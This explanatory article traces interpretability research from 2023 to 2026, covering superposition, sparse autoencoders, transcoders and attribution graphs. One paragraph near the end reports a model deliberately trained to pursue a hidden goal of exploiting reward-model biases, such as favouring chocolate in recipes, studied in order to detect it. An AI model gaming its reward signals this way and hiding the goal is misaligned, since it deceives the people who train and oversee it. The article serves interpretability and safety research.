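# How interpretability research moved between dictionary learning and interpretable training, 2023–2026

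## Superposition and two ways of dealing with it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Large language models are hard to study this way because training, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers that make up the model, and nothing in the usual training procedure rewards arrangements that a person could read. Researchers use two main strategies. In *dictionary learning*, they leave the finished model as it is and train a second, simpler network to split its internal activity into readable parts. In *interpretable training*, they change how they train the model so that its parts come out readable. Between 2023 and the end of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a number of startups shifted their effort between the two. Both strategies respond to the same suspected problem, superposition, which roughly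 means that a network crowds many concepts into too few neurons.

### Neurons, features and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each token has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately. An MLP layer multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix of weights to produce a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a vector it can add back to the stream. Each entry in the long middle list is a neuron, and its value for a given token is its activation.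 The simplest nonlinear function in use is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from an ideal in which each neuron represents one recognisable thing. In an image classifier, for example, a neuron might fire only for the colour red or only for a left-facing curve. Some real neurons come close to this, but many respond to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model trained for the paper, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and seeing one fire isn't enough to tell which of its meanings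 applies.

Researchers would instead like to read a model's *features*, the properties of the input that it represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Most researchers in the field assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector at any moment is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. These directions need not line up with individual neurons.

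One fairly harmless way for neurons to become polysemantic is rotation. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two features at right angles in a layer of two neurons. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the layer loses no information, and reversing the rotation restores one feature per neuron. A less harmless cause is a shortage of dimensions. A space with d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than d features must let some of their directions overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks do this, and it explains much of the polysemanticity researchers see. Researchers still dispute how much it explains. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary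 MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the learned dictionaries meant to replace them.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows why a network might accept overlap between features despite the risk of confusing them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer with two dimensions that has to store three features, red, green and blue. Each feature has an arrow of length one, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). The network stores a colour by adding up the arrows of the features present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow (multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results), then applies a ReLU.

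| Features present | Stored vector | Readout for red, green, blue | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only red is present, the overlap between the arrows adds −0.5 to each of the other two readouts. This leakage, called interference, is negative here, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the readout is exact. When red and green are both present, each is read out at half its true strength. When all three colours are present, the arrows cancel and the layer holds the same vector as it would for no colour, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

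The scheme's advantage therefore depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each colour appears independently with probability p, always at full strength. The alternative is to give red and green an axis each and drop blue, which produces a squared error of 1 whenever blue appears, or p on average. The three-arrow scheme produces an error of 0.5 when two colours appear together and 3 when all three do, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. For features present one time in a hundred, its average error is about 0.00015, against 0.01 for the alternative, or about 66 times smaller. The advantage disappears once p exceeds roughly 0.46. The ReLU matters as much as rarity. Shi and colleagues analyse an even smaller case, in which two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. There, a purely linear readout can never explain more than half the variance of either feature,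 however rare they are.

Elhage and colleagues found that such arrangements emerge from training alone. Their toy model compresses a list of feature values x into a narrow layer, then approximates the original list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions and b contains adjustable offsets. With five features and two dimensions, the model stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were usually present. When features were rare, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

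The trade-off improves in wider layers, because a space with many dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, with well-spread directions and a small negative offset, this readout identifies the active features with high probability as long as the number active at once stays below the order of d/log n, where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of features. Language seems to fit these conditions well, because most of the things a text could be about are absent from any given sentence.

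### Preventing superposition, or undoing it

Elhage and colleagues named three options for getting readable features despite superposition. The first is to build models without superposition, perhaps by training them so that few neurons fire at a time. The second is to leave superposition in place during training and afterwards use dictionary learning to find the model's feature directions, which outnumber its neurons. The third combines the two by training a model so that it is easier to decompose later.

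The usual tool for decomposing a finished model is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the vector x of activations that it takes as input. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes a list f of feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the decoder does nothing more than add up directions in the amounts listed in f. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations recorded from the model:

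Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, weighted by λ, and it pushes most entries of f to zero.

Without the sparsity penalty, the decomposition would be nearly meaningless, because different combinations of features can produce the same vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with red at 1/3 and nothing else, has the same two-dimensional vector as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is 1/3 for the dark red and 7/3 for the salmon. The autoencoder will therefore settle on the description with fewer and smaller parts, which is the right answer only if the model's own features are sparse. Training could also lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity, by shrinking every activation and lengthening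 every direction to match. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by holding each direction at a fixed length.

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. It does not describe how the layer produced them. For an MLP layer this is a real gap, because a typical SAE feature spreads over a large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and tracing how a feature before the layer affects one after it can mean following them all. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, kept the architecture and changed the target. Their transcoder, TC, takes the MLP layer's input x and tries to match the layer's output, with z as its list of feature activations:

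Loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The transcoder can then replace the layer. The direct effect of a feature in one transcoder on a feature in a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, which depends only on the trained weights and so is the same for every input. With SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP layer, researchers could measure such a connection only one input at a time, or average over many inputs and lose the detail of how it varies between them.

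### Anthropic's attempts at the training route

Anthropic tried to train readable models before it committed itself to decomposing them. In mid-2022, a few months before the toy-model work, its researchers replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with one they called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each neuron's activation by its softmax share, so a neuron's output shrinks when other neurons in the layer are more active. For example, suppose a layer has eight neurons and two activation vectors of length 4. In the first, one neuron has the value 4 and the rest are at zero. In the second, four neurons have the value 2 and the rest are at zero. After SoLU, the first vector has a length of about 3.5 and the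 second about 0.9. A feature on one neuron keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread across several loses most of it, which favors putting features on single neurons during training.

To test the effect, some of the researchers examined 600 neurons from models of five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. Half the neurons came from SoLU models and half from ordinary ones, and the researchers saw them in random order without labels. For each neuron, they read typically about 20 text passages on which it fired strongly, and recorded whether they could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what it responded to. They could do so for 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons.

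With SoLU and no other change, the models did about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers restored performance by adding an extra LayerNorm, a normalisation step that rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. But rescaling undoes much of the suppression. In the eight-neuron example, a plain LayerNorm brings the concentrated vector and the spread-out vector back to the same length. Anthropic's researchers came to believe that at least part of the recovery came from superposition returning through small activations. Features on single neurons would dominate when present, and when those were absent, features still spread across the layer would take effect. The 60% figure cannot rule this out, because the evaluators judged neurons from passages on which they fired strongly, and the spread-out features would be in the weak activations. Someone studying only the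 interpretable neurons might miss these features without realising it.

The training route looked more promising in toy models. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 rare features that had been compressed into 64 dimensions, using squared error as the loss. On this task, networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss whether their neurons were mostly polysemantic or mostly monosemantic. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one dedicated neuron, and 5 more had two. Starting the neurons with a strongly negative offset reliably steered training towards monosemantic networks. These networks needed more neurons than features, however, which increased computation. The obvious way to reduce that computation, a simple form of sparsity in the model, made the loss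 much worse.

Bricken and colleagues then reported why Anthropic had given up on the approach for language models. They had expected a model without superposition to perform badly but still be useful for research. So they trained models with the most extreme sparsity, allowing only one neuron in the layer to be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, because neurons that are never active together can't jointly represent a feature, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

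Their explanation depends on the loss function. Language models are trained on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and the text has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to divide its probability among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition. In this example, no dictionary could separate A from B afterwards, because they produce the same activation.

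The reason is that an on-off neuron carries the most information when it is on half the time, and a neuron devoted to one rare feature is nearly always off. The advantage of firing for several features grows as features become rarer. With a hundred equally common features instead of four, a neuron that fires for one feature gives a loss of 4.55, and one that fires for fifty gives 3.91.

If the same four-feature model is instead scored by the squared distance between its predicted probabilities and the right answer, both arrangements have a loss of exactly 0.5. This fits what Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger had found, that readable and unreadable networks can have equal loss, and it suggests that their result would not carry over to language models. It also gave Bricken and colleagues a reason to favour decomposition, since a sparse autoencoder trains on squared reconstruction error even when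 the model under study did not.

This seems a strong argument against forcing activations to be sparse, because an experiment and a simple mechanism both support it. The example gives weaker support to the wider conclusion Bricken and colleagues drew, that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models. The example has one neuron for four features, and a model with a neuron to spare for every feature would not face the same pressure to combine them, though nobody knew how many neurons that would take or how to pay for them. The example also does not address other kinds of constraints, such as limits on the connections between neurons.

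### Early 2023

Decomposition, meanwhile, had produced few results on real models. At the end of 2022 the London startup Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tested the method on artificial data built from twice as many known features as dimensions. A plain SAE recovered the true directions, which mildly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong ones. It did use the wrong ones when the sparsity penalty was too low. The range of suitable penalties spanned almost a factor of ten, and dictionaries up to eight times too large still worked fairly well. On a small language model, where nobody knew the true features, the measurements differed enough from the artificial case that Conjecture drew no conclusion. In January and February 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried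 again in *Minor sparse coding update*, using a tiny language model with a residual stream of only 16 numbers, and the measurements resembled the artificial case much more closely.

Anthropic spent the same months on ad-hoc experiments with real models, with interesting but inconclusive results. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, its interpretability team announced that it was now concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large, systematic attempt. The team acknowledged that it had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and so no sure way to choose how many a dictionary should contain. If there were too many, one true feature might split into several. Classical dictionary-learning algorithms trained reliably but were perhaps powerful enough to extract features that the model itself could not use. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they are built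 much like an MLP layer, but the team found them fragile and sensitive to their settings.

In May the team had only scattered cases in which a decomposition suggested a simple interpretation, and no convincing evidence that these were more than "a convenient lens". It hoped that the large attempt would either find superposition in real models or give good reason to turn against the method. Five months later, *Towards Monosemanticity* reported thousands of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

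## Anthropic's case for decomposing trained models, 2023–2025

Dictionary learning has a large practical advantage over interpretable training because it does not change the model. Anthropic's SoLU models, which were trained to be interpretable, matched ordinary ones only after the researchers partly undid the constraint that made them readable. A sparse autoencoder needs only a record of a model's activations, so researchers can apply it to a model already in use without making that model perform worse. The autoencoder still requires computing power.

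When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was, for the first time, "engineering rather than science". If that was right, most of the remaining work was to train bigger dictionaries on bigger models, and Anthropic already employed people who trained very large networks. It spent the next year and a half testing how far the claim held.

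### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they chose as perhaps the simplest language model that nobody really understood. Earlier researchers had analyzed a one-layer, attention-only model by rewriting its equations to eliminate the hidden states, but the nonlinear function in an MLP layer prevents this. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight per neuron, which included separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text.

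During training, some features stopped activating on any text, so the team periodically reset them to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Judging whether a dictionary was good was harder. Bricken and colleagues wanted each feature to have an understandable trigger and an understandable effect on the model's output, and they wanted the features together to account for much of what the layer does. They looked for a single number to measure all this, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

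Anthropic's researchers fell back on judgement to compare features with neurons. A human evaluator scored both for interpretability without knowing which were which, and gave the features much higher scores. In a second comparison, a language model wrote a short description of each feature or neuron, which was then scored by how well a model could predict its activations from the description alone. The features again scored higher.

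Both comparisons measure whether the texts that activate a unit have something in common. They support the claim that the dictionary's units are easier to read than this model's neurons, but they do not establish that the model computes with those units. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are in any deep sense made of features. They found that dictionaries trained on different models contained largely similar features, which suggests that the features are more than an accident of one training run. It is less clear how far the comparison with neurons applies to other models, because one would expect the crowding to be near its worst in a layer of 512 neurons that has to handle everything from Hebrew to DNA.

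### Thirty-four million features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They decomposed the residual stream at the middle of the model instead of an MLP layer. The residual stream is a shorter vector, so the autoencoder takes less compute to train, and the team expected the middle of the network to hold the most abstract features.

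Anthropic's team trained dictionaries of three sizes. The compute needed to train one is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so the same amount of compute can train a large dictionary for a few steps or a small one for many. The team ran many small experiments to find the split that gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The best numbers of features and steps both grew approximately as power laws in compute, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary, and extrapolated the best learning rate in the same way. AI companies use this method to plan the training of language models, and here too the loss fell predictably. The team acknowledged, though, that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability.

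| Features in the dictionary | Share that never activated on 10 million tokens | Features left, approximately | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Nearly two-thirds of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The last column shows feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific features in a larger one.

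The features that did work were much richer than those of the one-layer model. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and it also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. To test whether it affected behaviour as well, they steered the model with it. Steering means overriding a feature's activation while the model runs. If f is the feature's current activation, v the value the researchers want and d the feature's direction, scaled to length one, they in effect replace the residual-stream vector x with

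x + (v − f)d

Templeton and colleagues set v to ten times the feature's highest observed activation. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked what its form is, but with the feature turned up it said it was the bridge. It also brought up the bridge in answer to almost any other question.

Another feature fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, including division by zero and misspelled variable names, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team forced it on, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model responded to buggy code by predicting the output of the corrected version. A third feature marked functions that perform addition, including those that did so only by calling another function. When the team set that feature to five times its maximum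 activation, the model gave 3 as the result of a function multiplying 1 by 2 and described the function as computing a sum.

These experiments are good tests of the labels. The researchers named each feature from the texts that activated it, then switched it on where it had been inactive, and the effect matched the name. The experiments are weaker evidence about what the features do in normal use, because no ordinary text activates a feature at ten times its maximum, and a feature can have a dramatic effect at that level without mattering much on a typical input.

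Templeton and colleagues also checked that the dictionary's features did not just duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. When Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote and tested explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, the features again scored as more interpretable.

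### What the Sonnet dictionaries missed

A common alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one property. Templeton and colleagues saw two advantages in the dictionary. Researchers train it once and get millions of features, whereas each probe may need its own dataset. They can also find concepts in it that nobody had thought to look for. As an example, the team prompted Sonnet to forget a word. A transformer can't do this, but Sonnet responded that it had. The team noticed a feature for inner conflict among those active just before the response. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet's output included the word and an explanation that it could not forget things.

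They also built some probes from the same few examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and they could not steer the model with most of them. The team acknowledged that this is weak evidence about probes built from proper datasets, since probes do worst with only a few examples.

Most of the limits Templeton and colleagues listed concern completeness. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept got its own feature depended closely on how often people write about it. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features, and the largest had 12 million. Information about a concept can be present without a dedicated feature, because several broader features can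 specify the concept together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. Still, the team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set. Finding all the features in every layer with the existing method would have taken more computing power than training Sonnet did.

The claim that the main obstacle was "engineering rather than science" starts to look doubtful here. If decomposing a model takes more compute than training it, that is an engineering problem only if someone knows how to reduce the compute, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that the field would have to find much more efficient algorithms. They described several other problems as fundamental. Nobody had defined the right answer to optimise for, and dictionary learning on a single layer could not properly handle features that a model spreads over several layers. The L1 penalty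 made the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active features were. Attention layers probably also had superposition. The team had found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but said it had not shown any of them to be useful for safety.

### From a list of features to a mechanism

Anthropic also pointed out in its announcement that knowing what a model represents does not explain how it uses those representations. One experiment on Sonnet came close to showing this. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it completes correctly with Sacramento. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany fell. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles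 and the Los Angeles Lakers. Some of these would have been hard to find by activation strength alone, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th.

Readers supply the order that makes the list look like a chain of reasoning from the player to the team to the city to the state. All five features were at the same layer, and features at one layer can't cause each other, so the experiment could not show whether the Lakers feature leads to the California feature or whether the model gets to both separately. The researchers also called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, they found mostly features describing the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

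To connect features across layers, researchers turned to transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage with surnames. With sparse autoencoders, an experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activated a later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same. With a transcoder, researchers can check this directly from its fixed weights. In one case, they used the weights alone to work out which tokens would most directly activate a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature presumably responds to surnames of that kind. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each tool, all from one layer of a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, so the transcoder's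 were at least as easy to interpret.

A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, describes the change from sparse autoencoders to transcoders as a switch from modelling what a network represents to modelling what it computes. The note's author admits not having appreciated at the time how radical this was. A sparse autoencoder only has to reconstruct the network's activations. A transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the original network's, and a circuit drawn from it would then accurately describe the transcoder but not the original network.

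Single-layer transcoders leave one problem, which is that models spread their work over many layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical five-layer example. Two features are present in every layer, and a third, computed from them, is present in the last three. Training a separate autoencoder on each layer would turn these three features into 13 (two in each of five layers, plus three), and most of the connections between them would only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next. The paper proposes the crosscoder, a single dictionary that reads from and writes to many layers together, so it can represent a feature once across layers even if the feature's direction changes. When the team trained a crosscoder on an 18-layer model, most features' directions did drift considerably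 across layers.

For the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders. But each of its features has weights for every layer, so it takes more compute to train, and at large compute budgets it needed about twice as much to reach the same loss. It did describe the activity of the whole model with far fewer active features. The same method can compare two models by reading from both, though in the first experiments this produced many features the team did not understand. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that skipping over layers is conceptually risky, since a crosscoder's causal account probably differs from what the model does. They reported preliminary tests of a variant that combined the crosscoder with the transcoder, and this variant became Anthropic's main tool the following year.

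### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a method for drawing the steps a model takes on a single prompt. It begins with the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP layer there and of every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the transcoder computes a list of feature activations a(l), and from these an estimate ŷ(l) of the MLP layer's output:

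a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

The E and D matrices are learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training again trades reconstruction error against sparsity, both summed over all layers. The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

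The transcoder can replace all the MLP layers together, while the original attention layers keep running. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best version's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team left out tokens that the original model got wrong and those it predicted with more than 80% confidence, to avoid counting trivial ones. The match would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which is full of easy tokens. But matching the top token is a fairly low bar, and the other 50% of prompts are failures on the kind of prediction people would want explained. Errors build up partly because each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the team had trained the transcoder only on correct ones.

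A network that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, so the researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's estimate at every token. They add these differences back in as fixed vectors, which appear in the graph as error nodes. They also record each head's attention pattern and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps, and hold both fixed. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoders have captured the model's computation. A dictionary of random directions would match just as exactly, with almost all of the computation left in the error nodes.

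Freezing attention and normalisation simplifies the analysis, because features then affect each other only by addition and multiplication, apart from the threshold at which each one switches on. The nodes of the attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow's weight is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the strength of the connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2 to it. If a token adds 1.5 and an error node subtracts 0.5, the later feature receives 3 in total, all of which the graph accounts for. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced them.

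Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to its initial, and from there to the answer. The word "National" hardly features, although the model has to account for the N already in the prompt. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which their method leaves out.

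Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, since roughly a hundred features are active at each token. The team therefore prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. At the usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so a researcher reads through the features and groups those with similar meanings by hand. The tidy diagrams in Anthropic's publications come from this grouping, so they depend on the researcher's judgement about which features belong together.

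### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with Austin. The model might do this in two steps, identifying the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

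In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both this group and the Texas features feed into a group that promotes the word "Austin". Other arrows run straight from Dallas to Austin. So the model seems to work out the answer in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

All this describes the local replacement model. To test whether it also held for Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, having fixed the groups and their labels beforehand. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it answered with something other than a capital. They then switched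 off the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California features from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. The model answered Sacramento.

Some agreement between the graph and the experiments is guaranteed, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. They regard the model's final output as the best check because its agreement isn't guaranteed. By that standard, the California swap is strong evidence. The graph predicted one particular city, and the model produced it even though the prompt still said Dallas, which is difficult to explain unless something inside the model represents the state. The experiment doesn't show how much that representation matters without intervention, because the researchers chose the intervention's strength,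 and a strong enough one could overwhelm the shortcut.

The poetry example makes a better case for exploring without a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model does not plan ahead and picks its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, but they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line had begun. When they suppressed the rabbit features there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Suppressing them at any other token had no effect. A researcher could have tested for this with a probe, but only after suspecting that the model planned its rhymes and guessing that the plan would appear at the line break. The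 team found such features in only about half the poems they tried, and couldn't tell whether the model had not planned the others or the transcoder had missed the plan.

Anthropic's researchers also studied a version of the model that the company had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal: getting high scores from reward models (the automatic graders used in training) by exploiting their known biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. The features for these biases were active in every conversation with the assistant, on any subject. But when the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, those features had only a weak effect on the answer. General recipe features had most of the influence, so training seems to have linked chocolate directly to cooking. Someone who had only used a dictionary to find the bias features would have had a convincing but mostly wrong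 explanation of the recommendation.

### Coverage

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, though they found this difficult to quantify. The estimate is subjective and comes from people who know the tools well. The published examples come from the successful quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The work was also slow. For prompts of no more than a few dozen words, key mechanisms could become visible within ten minutes, but getting the overall picture usually took one or two hours, and running the experiments took additional time.

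Other groups have since reproduced the basic method. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, replicated it on a simple mechanism and concluded that cross-layer transcoders find interesting structure. It also saw hints that different kinds of sparse model may break up the same computation differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead uses a separate transcoder for each layer, which Ameisen and colleagues had also described as workable.

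Later work estimates coverage less subjectively with the replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that never passes through an error node. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a newer design and reports 0.617 on 100 prompts, selected with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base to exclude easy and repeated words. Nearly two-fifths of the influence in that test passes through at least one node that nobody can interpret. The two scores come from different models and prompts, so they don't show a trend. They also measure only how much of the graph has labels, so a graph with a high score can still describe the wrong mechanism.

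Some of the shortfall was an engineering problem. In Anthropic's tests, larger transcoders matched the original model more often than smaller ones, and *CLT-Forge* reports training a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on a single machine with eight GPUs. But more computing power would not supply the missing explanation of attention.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that searching a model with these tools and finding nothing wrong should only very slightly reduce the suspicion that the model was dangerous, because there was a significant chance that the search had missed the problem. They called the method a "stepping stone", doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best way to describe models in the long run, and thought it quite likely that they would later publish significantly different methods.

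## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and its decision to deprioritise them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also committed early to dictionary learning. In an April 2024 progress update, it said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic research on how they work. In March 2025, the month Anthropic published its attribution graphs, the DeepMind team announced that it was giving this basic research a lower priority. SAEs had just done worse than a much simpler method on a practical task.

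### More than 400 autoencoders

DeepMind first contributed improvements to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Templeton and colleagues had noted that the L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how active its features are. Suppose a feature has true strength a and the SAE gives it activation f. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the activation is too small by λ/2, and more training doesn't correct it.

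The ReLU causes a related problem, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) illustrates with a feature that is present half the time. Interference from other features makes the encoder's readings noisy. They average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with no offset would give a false positive in half the cases where the feature is absent. An offset of −1 reduces this to about 16% of those cases, but it also subtracts 1 from the readings when the feature is present, so a typical 2 becomes 1. A gated SAE avoids this trade-off by calculating separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

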